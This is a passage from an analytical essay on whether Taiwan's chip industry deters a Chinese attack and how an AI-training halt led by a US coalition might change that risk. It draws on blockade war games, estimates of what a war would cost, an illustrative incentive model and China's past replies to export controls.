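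The American response to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait is also a poor guide to what the United States would do over Taiwan. China has nuclear weapons, which Iraq did not. Kuwait was exporting oil again within months of its liberation, even though retreating Iraqi troops had set fire to hundreds of wells. Fighting around TSMC's factories would shut them down whoever won, and rebuilding them would take years. American dependence on Taiwan is therefore a strong reason for Washington to prevent a war, but a weaker reason to join one after the factories have stopped.

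Defense Priorities thinks belief in the silicon shield probably contributed to Taiwan's low defence spending, in which case chips partly replaced other deterrents instead of adding to them.

### Control of a network hub

Addison assumed that dependence makes governments cautious. Similarly, liberal scholars of international relations such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye had long argued that force becomes less useful when countries depend on one another through many overlapping networks. In *Weaponised Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) reply that such networks tend to grow around a few hubs, which makes the dependence lopsided. A government with legal authority over a hub can use it against others if its domestic institutions let it give orders to the companies there. It can watch what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect") or cut an opponent off (the "chokepoint effect").

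Two cases show how much institutions matter. As long as they agreed, the United States and its allies could both monitor the financial messaging system, which banks use to send each other payment instructions, and cut others off from it. On the internet, the United States could make companies hand over information, but it had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries out.

Farrell and Newman don't analyse chips, though they mention early signs of the same process in supply chains in a footnote and cite the pressure on Huawei. Their theory fits TSMC fairly well. Washington meets both conditions through the foreign direct product rule and the office that enforces it. Taipei has authority over the factories, but its export law had no entry for advanced AI chips. The chokepoint effect is strong, as Huawei's lost phone sales showed. The panopticon effect is weaker than one might expect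 for such a central company, since TSMC made about two million dies that ended up with Huawei.

The comparison with finance fails because of geography. SWIFT, the main financial messaging company, has its headquarters in Belgium, and no country it has cut off was in a position to occupy it. TSMC's main factories are about 160 km from the Chinese coast. The theory explains how Washington can hurt China through Taiwan, but predicting China's response requires a theory of what governments do when they expect to lose a vital supply.

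### Expecting to lose trade

The American political scientist Dale Copeland proposed trade-expectation theory. According to *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026), the theory holds that trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect secure future access to markets and resources. If a country depends heavily on trade and its leaders expect to lose it, that dependence becomes a reason to start a war.

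Japan in 1941 is the usual example of a supply cutoff giving a dependent country a reason to attack. Japan bought roughly four-fifths of its oil from the United States. In July Washington froze Japanese assets, which soon stopped the oil shipments and left Japan with stocks for perhaps two years. In December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and began a campaign that captured the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. Dependence on American oil had given Japan's leaders a reason for caution, but once they expected no more deliveries, they had a reason to act before their stocks ran down.

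China has been losing access to the best chips in stages since 2020 and has not gone to war over them. This counts against a simple version of the theory, in which any large cut-off leads to an attack. It is weaker evidence against Copeland's version, because Washington has tightened and loosened its controls so often that Beijing could reasonably hope for better terms. A chip shortage also does damage more slowly than an oil shortage, because installed chips keep working.

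In this theory, expectations about future supply matter more than this year's sales, which affects how a halt should be designed. An open-ended embargo would leave Beijing with nothing to wait for, while supply conditioned on a halt would let it get chips again by joining. Pham and Scholten recommend that export controls have expiry dates and clear conditions for removal, and a published membership rule would be such a condition. The rule would reassure Beijing only if Chinese leaders believed that Washington would let the chips through and not find another reason to refuse.

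### The shield as a target

*Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) argues that the United States leads China narrowly in AI and that this lead depends largely on chips from Taiwan. American export controls have cut China off from the same chips. A war that stopped the factories would therefore hurt China less than it once would have, and would deprive the United States of the main source of its advantage. If Chinese leaders came to think that the United States was about to pull too far ahead to catch, they might attack Taiwan partly to stop the supply of chips.

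Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubt that the United States can become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. After that, an attack would do less harm to American AI, so a Chinese government that wanted to cause such harm would want to act sooner, which makes the motive more dangerous. Xi Jinping has told his armed forces to be ready to invade by 2027, and the Communist Party congress late that year may be his last as leader. Taiwan and the United States both elect presidents in 2028.

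Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect politics to remain Beijing's main consideration, and they don't predict a war over chips. They list several reasons for Beijing to wait, including a weak economy and corruption scandals in the armed forces. Chinese leaders may also think that American companies exaggerate how close they are to human-level AI, and China has put much of its effort into applications such as robotics.

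The argument that China has lost its stake in Taiwan's factories is probably overstated. Chinese companies still buy phone chips and other ordinary products from TSMC, and China remains one of Taiwan's largest export markets. China is cut off from the chips that matter most for AI, so the argument is stronger if its government cares mainly about the AI race than if it also worries about its electronics industry.

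*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), written from an American perspective, similarly claims that an invasion would set back Western AI far more than Chinese AI and could give China a decisive lead. It argues that the West relies on Taiwan for its AI chips, while China spends about as much on chipmaking every year as the total funding in the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidised factories in the United States. It recommends that Western governments pay for chip factories at home.

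The first part of the claim is plausible, because China already gets few of Taiwan's best chips and so has less new supply to lose. A decisive Chinese lead is much less likely, because an invasion would not remove the chips that American companies already own. Pham and Scholten cite estimates that the United States has 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China has 15%, a ratio of about five to one, though they note that the Federal Reserve considers the data uncertain. If the American stock stopped growing on the day of the invasion, China would need almost four years to catch up if its own stock grew by half each year, or a little over two years if it doubled each year.

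Both estimates rest on assumptions that favor China. American companies could still buy from Samsung, Intel and TSMC's Arizona factory, though packaging would limit their supply. SMIC, which makes Huawei's accelerators, relies on foreign machines and materials, and wartime sanctions would be far stricter than today's. Even so, an invasion could shrink the American lead considerably, and Chinese leaders might act on a more optimistic estimate.

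If Beijing only wanted to slow American AI, however, almost any other method would be easier than occupying an island of 23 million people. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival powers to threaten each other's AI projects with sabotage, ranging from cyberattacks on training runs to strikes on data centres. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) adds chip factories to the possible targets. It argues that if superintelligence promised its first owner military dominance, even over nuclear powers, a rival might risk a limited attack rather than face certain domination.

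The race for AI therefore gives China a better reason to disrupt Taiwan's factories than to conquer the island. It could still be the deciding factor in an invasion that Beijing already wanted for political reasons. It might also make a blockade more attractive, because stopping the chips would be useful to China even if Taiwan didn't surrender.

Katzke and Futerman also give a reason to think a halt would reduce the danger. In their view, each power would rather hold back than race if it could verify that the other was holding back too. If verification worked, China would no longer have to fear an American superintelligence and would gain much less by stopping the factories.

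### Whether China could use captured factories

Some American officials have worried that China might want Taiwan's chip factories. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, warned in 2021 that if China absorbed Taiwan, the United States could fall from two chip generations ahead to two behind. Defense Priorities, which considers such fears exaggerated, quotes a Chinese economist who said in 2022 that China "must seize TSMC" if it faced sanctions like those on Russia. The economist was describing a response to being cut off, much as Copeland's theory would predict, rather than a reason to seize the company in peacetime.

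Pham and Scholten argue that China could not run TSMC's factories if it captured them, because TSMC depends on foreign suppliers, which in turn depend on others, such as the German makers of the lasers and optics in ASML's machines. They call this arrangement a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers locked their shields together. If TSMC could make its best chips with only Taiwanese inputs, they write, China would have good reason to invade, because it could take over the plants and lead the industry. Instead, China would inherit machines that nobody would service, unlike Imperial Japan, which could pump oil from the fields it captured. Defense Priorities adds that an occupying army would struggle to keep TSMC's engineers.

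This is a convincing reason not to fear capture, but it does not rebut Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, because a government that wanted to deny chips to the United States would benefit from a factory that made nothing. ASML can reportedly disable its machines remotely, which makes capture pointless but would also help an attacker that wanted to stop production.

Pham and Scholten's broader argument, which does bear on denial, is that a war would cut China's own electronics and chip industries off from the foreign suppliers they still depend on. This prospect deters Beijing only while the dependence lasts, and they think American policy is reducing that dependence, because every export control pushes China to replace another foreign part. They cite assessments that China won't have a working extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine of its own before 2030, so the deterrent should hold for some years.

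They accept that strict controls could be the better choice if the danger of war falls mostly in the next few years, because a technological lead would then matter more than long-term deterrence. People who want a halt soon because they expect superintelligence soon are in much the same position, and might reasonably accept weaker deterrence in the 2030s.

These authors disagree more sharply about moving production abroad. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect it to eventually reduce China's gain from an attack, because the United States would lose less. Pham and Scholten worry that a United States with its own chips would be less willing to defend Taiwan. They think rebuilding the whole supply chain inside the United States would be a mistake, but they don't object to TSMC's factories in Arizona, which still depend on suppliers in several allied countries. Both effects are real, and which is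 larger depends on how much the AI race motivates China.

### Threatening to destroy the factories

*Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021), published in the US Army War College's journal, proposes a more drastic step, in which Taiwan would promise to destroy TSMC's factories if China invades. The title comes from a Chinese proverb that no egg can stay whole beneath a broken nest.

They argue that the United States can no longer count on stopping an invasion, so it should make sure that China would regret a successful one. They report that a Chinese analyst with naval connections told them the invasion force aimed to succeed within 14 hours and expected the Americans and Japanese to need 24 to respond. That is a remarkable claim from one unnamed source, but their argument depends only on the weaker premise that China would probably win.

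Destroying Taiwan's chip factories would stop much of China's high-tech industry during a war and cause damage lasting years afterwards. The Communist Party, whose authority rests partly on economic growth, would face blame. To make the threat believable, McKinney and Harris suggest an automatic mechanism that would destroy the factories once an invasion was confirmed, public commitments by Taiwan's leaders, and plans to evacuate the engineers. They also propose economic sanctions and missile strikes on Chinese chip factories, including SMIC's in Shanghai. They don't expect any one of these punishments to be enough to deter an invasion.

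The proposal also has a conciliatory half, which its critics tend to ignore. Deterrence depends on how bad both peace and war look, and McKinney and Harris think peace has become less acceptable to Beijing as Taiwanese people have lost interest in unification. They want Washington to state plainly that it has no plans to support independence. In 1975 Mao Zedong told Henry Kissinger that he would not want Taiwan back yet because it was "not wantable", and McKinney and Harris hope to persuade his successors of the same thing.

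The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* makes three objections to the threat. China would want Taiwan just as much if it were a poor farming island, so losing the factories wouldn't deter it. Talk of destroying them also helps Chinese propaganda. In early 2023 Chinese state media and then the foreign minister, Qin Gang, accused the United States of having a "plan for the destruction of Taiwan". Destroying the factories is also unnecessary, because Washington could make them useless to China by withholding machinery and maintenance.

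The point about maintenance is strong if the aim is only to keep China from using the factories. The point about propaganda also matters for a halt, because Taiwan would have to trust the country asking it to give up sales. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* points out that destroying TSMC at the start of a war would weaken Taiwan's defence, because Taiwan needs advanced chips for its own missiles. It favours a chip embargo on China instead.

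A threat to destroy the factories is least effective when China is already under a chip embargo. In 2021, McKinney and Harris could still describe TSMC as China's most important chip supplier. A country that no longer gets the chips loses little if the factories are destroyed, and if it wants to slow American AI, their destruction would help it do so. Only the threat to SMIC would remain effective, because China would depend on SMIC more than before.

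Sweden's experience in the Second World War is a limited precedent for Taiwan. Sweden threatened to wreck its iron mines if Germany invaded, and Germany never did. But Sweden was selling Germany millions of tonnes of ore a year at the time, so Germany could get the ore without a war and would have lost it by starting one. If Taiwan stopped supplying China, it could not make the same threat.

### An illustrative model

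The arguments are easier to compare in a formula. Suppose that China's incentive to attack is

*P* + *dG* − (*W* + *dU*) − *aL*

where zero is the value of leaving Taiwan alone. A positive result means that attacking looks better than waiting, and a negative one means that it looks worse. The numbers below are invented. Only the direction in which each change moves the result is meant seriously.

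| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *P* | Political gain from taking Taiwan | 50 |
| *W* | Basic cost of a war | 100 |
| *d* | How far China's rivals depend on Taiwan's factories, from 0 to 1 | 1, unless stated |
| *G* | China's gain if fully dependent rivals lose their supply | 40, unless stated |
| *U* | Added cost of the American response that full dependence brings | 20 |
| *a* | China's own access to Taiwan's chips, from 0 to 1 | Varies |
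| *L* | Value to China of full access | 30 |

Addison's claim that China would lose its chips in a war corresponds to *aL*, although he said little about that loss. His claim about American intervention corresponds to *dU*, and the target argument to *dG*. With open trade, the result is 50 + 40 − (100 + 20) − 30, or −60. The next table gives the same calculation for the other cases.

| Case | *a* | *d* | *G* | Result |
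|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open trade | 1 | 1 | 40 | −60 |
| China cut off during an AI race | 0 | 1 | 40 | −30 |
| China cut off, half of its rivals' supply moved abroad | 0 | 0.5 | 40 | −40 |
| Coalition-first halt that Beijing believes | 0 | 1 | 10 | −60 |
| Coalition-first halt that Beijing doubts | 0 | 1 | 40 | −30 |
| Joint halt with China as a member | 0.5 | 1 | 10 | −75 |

Cutting China off raises its incentive to use force by 30, because it no longer has any supply to protect. If Beijing believes that the coalition has stopped training, *G* falls, because rivals who have stopped racing gain less from the chips and China gains less by stopping them. With these numbers, the two changes cancel out. If Beijing suspects that the coalition is still training in secret or will soon resume, only the first change happens, and the halt is as dangerous as an ordinary embargo.

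China is now somewhere between open trade and a complete cut-off. If its access is 0.5, the incentive is −45, and a coalition-first halt would make an attack less likely than it is today if Beijing believed the coalition was sincere, but more likely if Beijing doubted it. If Beijing thought the coalition had an even chance of being sincere, the average incentive would also be −45, so the halt would not change the likelihood of an attack. The organisers would therefore have a good reason to show China evidence of compliance before China joined, for example by admitting Chinese observers to American data centres.

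The result in the table is lowest when China joins. As a member, China would get some chips that it could lose by attacking, and it would have less to fear from American AI.

Moving factories abroad lowers *d*, which reduces both China's gain and the expected American response. It raises the incentive to attack only when *U* is larger than *G*. During an AI race, with *G* at 40, moving half the supply abroad makes an attack less attractive. Under a halt that Beijing believes is real, *G* is only 10, and the same move slightly raises the value to China of attacking, from −60 to −55. Pham and Scholten would then be right to worry about American willingness to defend Taiwan. The new factories would still give the coalition reserve capacity if the halt broke down.

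The formula describes a single moment, so it doesn't capture how China's incentive to attack could shrink as its rivals move their supply away from Taiwan. If *P* were 85 instead of 50, a China that was cut off would score +5 while its rivals depended fully on Taiwan, but −5 once half of their supply had moved, so it would attack now or not at all. With *P* at 50, both scores are well below zero, so the shift gives China no reason to hurry.

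The formula also treats every use of force as the same choice. A missile strike could stop the factories without winning the island, which would give China *G* but not *P*, and a blockade might bring part of each with smaller losses. The formula sets the value of waiting at zero, which leaves out McKinney and Harris's point that peace can become harder for Beijing to accept. It also leaves out the possibility that a Chinese leader misjudges the American response, as Saddam did, and the effect of China's own chip industry, which would reduce *L* as it improved.

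The model's main weakness is that it reduces Beijing's reasons for wanting Taiwan to a single number. In the table, the chip terms together add at most 20 to the incentive to attack and subtract at most 25. They can change China's decision only if the political gain, *P*, is no more than 20 below the basic cost of war, *W*, and no more than 25 above it. The two articles from the Council on Foreign Relations imply that the gap between *P* and *W* is usually much wider. If so, Chinese leaders who thought they were losing the chance to unify would attack whatever happened to the chips, and leaders who thought unification could wait would not start a war to get them.

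## War games, cost estimates and China's own conduct

The evidence about a conflict over Taiwan comes from war games, economists' estimates of the losses, and China's behavior so far. Nobody produced this evidence to find out whether a chip cut-off would make an attack more likely, so it has to be interpreted with some care.

### The invasion and blockade games

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) published the best-known public simulation of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, *The First Battle of the Next War*, in 2023. The game was played 24 times, with teams of experts representing China, Taiwan, Japan and the United States. According to Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis*, the invasion was set in 2026, each turn covered three and a half days, and most games simulated three or four weeks. The staff settled battles with rules based partly on past wars and partly on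 the estimated chance that a weapon destroys its target.

In most runs of the war game, China's invasion failed and Taiwan stayed self-governing. But American and allied forces lost tens of thousands of troops, hundreds of aircraft and dozens of ships, and China's losses were also heavy. These results depend on American forces joining the fight and using bases in Japan. China won when Taiwan had to fight alone.

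The same team's 2025 blockade study, *Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025), describes 26 games set in 2028. No public series of comparable size seems to have followed in 2026. In 21 of the games, the staff fixed how far each side would escalate and simulated 20 weeks. In the other five, outside experts could escalate as they chose, and the games covered three to five weeks. The table gives results from five of the 21 games with fixed escalation.

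| What China did | Who opposed it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coast guard and militia boarded ships without shooting | Taiwan, only in its own waters | 13% of merchant ships got through |
| Submarines and mines attacked ships | Taiwan, with American weapons but no American forces | China destroyed about 40% of inbound ships |
| Open attacks on ships at sea | Taiwan and the United States, escorting convoys | Electricity fell to 35% of normal, then recovered |
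| Unrestricted conventional war | Taiwan alone | No ship in either convoy arrived |
| Unrestricted conventional war | The United States, also unrestricted, with Taiwan and Japan | Imports recovered; about 20,500 deaths in the coalition and 13,500 in China's forces |

In the war games, Taiwan could defeat China's coast guard and militia if it was willing to use force outside its own waters, but it needed American help once China used its navy. Escalation was hard to control, and two of the five free games ended with American missiles hitting the Chinese mainland and Chinese missiles hitting Guam and Japan.

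The designers named no winners, because a blockade succeeds only if one side gives up, and they could not know how much hardship either side would accept. None of the players came from China, and their instructions were to make the most effective moves they could rather than guess what real governments would do. The games are therefore good evidence of what is militarily possible, but much weaker evidence of what Beijing would choose.

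### Whether chips affected the players' decisions

The games can't test whether chips deter China, because each one starts after Beijing has decided to act. Chips also don't seem to have mattered much once play began. At the launch of the blockade study, recorded in CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025), Jacob Heim of the RAND Corporation described playing on the China team. He said his team was bolder when it thought it could still invade if the blockade failed, and he stressed how other countries would react to China's legal justification. He did not mention chips when explaining the team's choices. Eric Heginbotham, one of the designers, recalled that all the teams often wanted a way out because they saw dangers ahead.

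China's need for Taiwanese chips affected the kind of blockade it imposed in the games, though the designers had already decided that there would be one. Cancian first assumed that China would stop all trade across the strait. Trade experts objected that this would hurt China, which puts Taiwanese chips into cars and appliances worth far more than the chips, so the designers let cross-strait trade continue in the milder scenarios. If Taiwan had stopped selling chips to China under a halt, Beijing would have less reason to leave that trade open.

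At the same event, Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, said China could use chips as a pretext for action against Taiwan. Beijing could call the action a quarantine inside its own country and say it was responding to a breach of Chinese law, such as a law on making or exporting chips. If Taiwan refused to supply China under a halt agreement, the refusal would suit that pretext well.

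### Taiwan's imported gas

Taiwan imports about 97% of its energy. It generates nearly half of its electricity from natural gas and can store only about 10 days' supply of the gas, according to the Washington-based Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025). The gas arrives as a chilled liquid in special tankers that can unload only at special terminals, so smugglers could not bring it in as they might food or spare parts.

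In every CSIS blockade scenario, Taiwan ran out of natural gas after about 10 days. Cancian also calculated what would happen if nothing reached the island.

| Week | Fuel | Electricity, compared with normal | Chipmaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Stocks cover the shortfall | Close to 100% | Normal |
| 3 | Gas runs out | 73% | Normal, while most other factories halve their output |
| 9 | Coal runs out | 24% | Practically stops |
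| 21 | Oil runs out | 17% | Stopped; only emergency services have reliable power |

Chipmaking lasts for two months in this model because the government gives it priority for electricity and water, and because its materials and products are light enough to travel by air. With two more weeks of stored fuel and strict rationing, chip output would fall to half in about the twelfth week. If Taiwan had replaced more of its coal with gas, most of the economy would shut down by the seventh week. The model includes power from Taiwan's last nuclear station, which closed in May 2025. The closure removed about 6% of electricity production, so shortages would now come somewhat sooner.

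Giving TSMC priority for electricity can't protect it for long, because it uses so much. S&P Global Ratings, a credit-rating company, estimated that TSMC used 8% of Taiwan's electricity in 2023 and would use nearly 24% by 2030. With total supply at 24% of normal, as in the ninth week, TSMC would need a third of the remaining electricity at its 2023 share and practically all of it at its 2030 share, while hospitals and water pumps would need it too.

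If China relied on fuel shortages alone, a blockade meant to deprive the United States of AI chips would therefore take about two months to work. China could stop chip exports sooner by closing Taiwan's airspace. It could also bomb the power grid, and in one game this cut electricity to zero by the fifth week, but the blockade would then no longer be limited.

### What a war or blockade would cost

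Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimated that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost $10.6 trillion in the first year. It modelled five scenarios, including war and a complete blockade.

| Change in GDP in the first year | War | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| World | −9.6% | −5.3% |
| Taiwan | −40% (assumed from other wars) | −12.5% |
| China | −11% | −8.9% |
| United States | −6.6% | −3.2% |

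South Korea would lose 23% of its GDP in a war and Japan 14.7%, because both depend on the electronics trade and on shipping near the fighting. Bloomberg Economics assumes in its model that each crisis lasts a year, although it thinks a war might last a few months and a blockade less than a year. It also assumes that a blockade stops Taiwan's chip exports at once. If chips could still leave by air, as Cancian assumes, the losses would build up more slowly.

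The estimate covers lost chips, lost trade and falling financial markets, but does not divide the total among them. An exact division would mean little because, for each industry, the model counts only the larger of the chip loss and the trade loss. Its assumptions still allow a rough one. Industries that use chips directly produce 5.3% of the world's output, or almost $6 trillion a year. In the blockade, their output falls by 30% to 60%, depending on how advanced the chips they use are. In the war, it falls by 65% to 75% outside China and by 30% inside it. The table assumes that a third of these industries are in China.

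| Estimate | World loss | Direct loss in chip-using industries | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Economics, blockade | about $5.9 trillion | $1.8–3.5 trillion | 30–60% |
| Bloomberg Economics, war | $10.6 trillion | about $3.1–3.5 trillion | about 30% |

Suppliers to these industries would lose business too, so the full effect of losing chips would be larger. The rest of the estimated cost comes from trade, shipping and finance. In the war scenario, all trade between the United States and China ends, and American allies impose 50% tariffs on Chinese goods.

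An older estimate by the Rhodium Group, a research firm, attributes a larger share of the cost to chips. Rhodium estimated that a year-long blockade would cost at least $2 trillion or so. The Stimson Center's *Would Anyone “Win” a Taiwan Conflict?* cites Rhodium's figure of about $1.6 trillion for the industries that need Taiwan's chips. The true share must be below the 80% these figures suggest, because the $1.6 trillion is company revenue, which includes the cost of parts bought from other firms. Rhodium also left out sanctions and any military response, which account for much of Bloomberg's total.

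The world total has hardly changed since January 2024, when Bloomberg Economics first estimated it at about $10 trillion, according to The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*. China's estimated loss has fallen from 16.7% of its GDP in the 2024 study to 11% now. In the newer model, China keeps its own ordinary chips at home, which cushions its factories and may explain part of the difference. In a 2016 study that had little to do with chips, RAND estimated that a severe year-long war would cost China 25% to 35% of its GDP. China would evidently lose a large part of its GDP in a war even if it bought nothing from TSMC.

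The chip losses in these estimates fall mainly on makers of phones, computers, cars and machinery. China buys few AI accelerators made in Taiwan, because American rules already block most of them. A halt that stopped only AI chips would leave China with almost as much to lose from a war as it has now. A halt that also stopped all chips at 28nm or newer would impose much of that loss before any war began, which is a strong argument for keeping the controls narrow.

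Milder pressure would cost China far less. Bloomberg Economics estimates that rising tension, with minor clashes and more Chinese attempts to control the waters around Taiwan, would reduce China's GDP by 0.6%. It considers this the most likely of its five scenarios and gives a total blockade a low probability.

### How Beijing has responded to chip restrictions

Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its entity list in June 2025. Beijing's most concrete response may have come on 9 July, when China's commerce ministry banned exports of goods with military uses to eight Taiwanese companies and institutes. All eight worked in defence, aerospace or related fields, and none was a chipmaker. Beijing had other reasons for the ban. The ministry accused the eight of helping Taiwan to arm, and Taiwan's annual military exercise began the same day.

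China's replies to American restrictions have been easier to interpret. On 29 September 2025 Washington extended its Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Ten days later Beijing announced export controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets, motors and some chipmaking equipment. *China's Major Escalation Of Export Control Measures* (2025), by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, lists seven announcements, which also covered lithium batteries and very hard materials such as synthetic diamond. For the first time, China claimed authority over rare earth products made abroad, in rules that closely resemble the American foreign direct product rule.

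These rules could have reached TSMC, because they called for case-by-case approval of rare earths used to make logic chips at 14nm or below. Taiwan's economy ministry expected little effect, because the island gets most of the rare earth products it needs from Europe, the United States and Japan. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October, Beijing suspended the new controls and Washington suspended its ownership rule, both for a year. So China won a concession on export controls by withholding minerals, without putting any pressure on Taiwan.

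The American rule of November 2026 has tested that bargain. China's foreign ministry called it "a typical act of economic coercion" and promised "necessary measures", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted but asked for talks, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. In the published statements, the ministries blamed Washington and did not mention Taiwan, even though the rule limits which chips TSMC may make for Chinese customers. Xi still received Trump in Shenzhen two days later.

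Beijing can care a lot about chips and still show restraint. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said that export controls upset Chinese leaders more than almost anything except perhaps Taiwan, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). The same article describes a tacit understanding that Washington will hold off on new technology restrictions while China keeps exporting critical minerals. Both governments wanted to preserve their trade truce, which is enough to explain a mild first reply.

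### How many AI chips China can make

China would have less to fear from a cut-off if Huawei and SMIC could replace Taiwan's factories, but they are still far from doing so. Neither company publishes its output, and outside estimates vary widely. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C accelerators in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies across its Ascend range.

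Huawei's 910C has two dies and about 80% of an H100's rated speed. If Huawei met its target of 1.6 million dies and each equalled half a 910C, they would have the computing power of about 640,000 H100s. That is less than 2% of the roughly 35 million H100-equivalents the world would make in 2026 if Epoch AI's trend continued. Chips from other Chinese designers would add to China's share. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that the computing power of Huawei's output would equal 4% of Nvidia's in 2026, falling to 2% in 2027 because Nvidia's would grow faster.

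SMIC makes its most advanced chips without extreme-ultraviolet machines, which requires more steps and ruins more dies. In February 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that about 40% of the AI dies SMIC made for Huawei worked, double the share a year earlier. The supply of high-bandwidth memory may limit output even more. The United States restricted sales of this memory to China in December 2024, and Huawei has since begun to design its own.

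Chinese AI companies have filled the gap with foreign chips. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected rented data centres abroad to supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips to supply another 7%, according to The Business Times. The day after the rule came out, shares in the Chinese AI developers MiniMax and Z.ai fell more than 6%, while SMIC's rose as much as 9%. Investors evidently expected the rule to hurt China's AI companies for now and to bring Chinese chipmakers more orders.

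Even this small share would be enough for China to break a halt by training forbidden models. Running at 40% of their rated speed for 100 days, one year's domestic chips (640,000 H100-equivalents) could do about 2,000 times as much computation as the training limit that Scher and colleagues propose would allow.

### Military exercises and their timing

China's large military exercises have followed political events rather than chip restrictions. If the restrictions made Beijing more willing to use force, military pressure on Taiwan might rise after them. The table lists the large exercises that China's military announced between August 2022 and December 2025.

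| Exercise | Political event shortly before | Days between them |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei | 2 |
| April 2023 | President Tsai Ing-wen met Pelosi's successor in the United States | 3 |
| August 2023 | Lai Ching-te, then vice-president, returned from a trip with stops in the United States | 1 |
| May 2024 | Lai became president | 3 |
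| October 2024 | Lai gave his first National Day speech as president | 4 |
| April 2025 | Lai called China a "foreign hostile force" | 19 |
| December 2025 | Washington announced $11 billion of arms for Taiwan | about 11 |

China's military exercises have also become more like a blockade. In October 2024 Chinese forces practised blockading the island, and in April 2025 they simulated strikes on ports and energy sites, especially gas terminals, according to Cancian. In December 2025 they held live-fire drills and practised sealing off major ports.

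Chip restrictions have usually brought a reply in trade.

| Chip restriction | China's trade response | Announced exercise within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| US controls, 7 October 2022 | A complaint to the World Trade Organization in December | None |
| Tighter US controls, 17 October 2023 | Permits required for graphite exports, announced three days later | None |
| US controls on memory and chipmaking tools, 2 December 2024 | A ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, one day later | None, but a large unannounced naval deployment |
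| Taiwan's listing of Huawei and SMIC, 10 June 2025 | Possibly the ban on exports to eight Taiwanese organisations | None |
| US ownership rule, 29 September 2025 | Rare earth controls, ten days later | None |

China's motive for the naval deployment of December 2024 is unclear. The deployment began a week after the American controls, but also a few days after Lai returned from a Pacific tour with stops in Hawaii and Guam.

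Together, the two tables suggest that Beijing uses military exercises to answer political challenges over Taiwan's status, and trade measures to answer chip controls. The Chinese military's statements support this, as they have usually presented the exercises as warnings to supporters of independence and to foreign governments. But Beijing has also used trade measures in disputes over Taiwan. In January 2026 it banned exports of goods with military uses to Japan's armed forces, after the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that Japan might fight over Taiwan.

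The timing in the second table can't rule out a moderate link between the chip restrictions and China's exercises. China held seven announced exercises in about 1,250 days, so a 30-day period chosen at random had roughly a 17% chance of including the start of one. If the exercises were unrelated to chips, there would be about a 40% chance that none began within 30 days after any of the five restrictions.

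Political events are also so common that one usually occurs in the few weeks before any exercise. The short gaps in 2022, 2023 and 2024 are unlikely to be coincidence, though the 19-day gap before the April 2025 exercise more plausibly is. Armed forces plan such large operations well before they announce them, so a political event may sometimes have affected only the date or name of an exercise China already intended to hold.

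American politics complicates the comparison further. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often threatens or adopts technology restrictions before he meets Xi. Beijing has reasons to avoid a military crisis just before a summit. The two leaders met three times in 2026, so a quiet month after a chip rule that year might show only that China wanted the next meeting to go ahead. A more hostile American government might also tighten chip controls and sell Taiwan more weapons at the same time. Chinese military exercises held in response to the arms sales would then seem to be a response to the chip controls.

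Slower changes are even harder to attribute. Bloomberg Economics' index of Chinese military activity and official statements has risen markedly since Lai took office in May 2024, though it remains below its August 2022 peak. Washington also tightened its chip controls several times over that period. If losing access to chips gradually made Chinese leaders more willing to use force, the effect might appear in military spending or secret plans years before it appeared in an exercise.

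### How Beijing might respond to a halt

China's past conduct is a reasonable guide to how it would respond to a halt in which Washington writes the rules and TSMC obeys them. Beijing would probably blame the United States first and restrict mineral exports, which worked in 2025 and did China little harm. Countries that joined the halt would need stocks of rare earths and magnets before it began.

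A Taiwanese law refusing chips to China would be a less familiar case. Beijing could treat it as a trade restriction or as a claim to sovereignty, and it has responded very differently to the two. Lonnie Henley, a former American intelligence officer quoted by Cancian, thinks China will attack only if it decides that peaceful unification has become impossible, and that this decision depends on politics in Taipei and Washington. On that view, the law's wording might matter more than the number of chips it withheld. It would be safer for Taipei to present the law as compliance with a multilateral agreement and to avoid language implying that Taiwan is a separate state.

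If Beijing acted against Taiwan, customs inspections of ships would suit it better than an invasion or a total blockade. It could cite a breach of Chinese law, as Swift suggested, and let its own trade with the island continue. In the mildest blockade war game, the coast guard and militia stopped most ships without firing a shot. Holding up a few gas tankers would take even less effort and would start to threaten Taiwan's electricity supply within two weeks. A coalition that asked Taiwan to withhold chips would therefore need to arrange tankers, insurance and larger gas stocks for the island before Taiwan withheld any.
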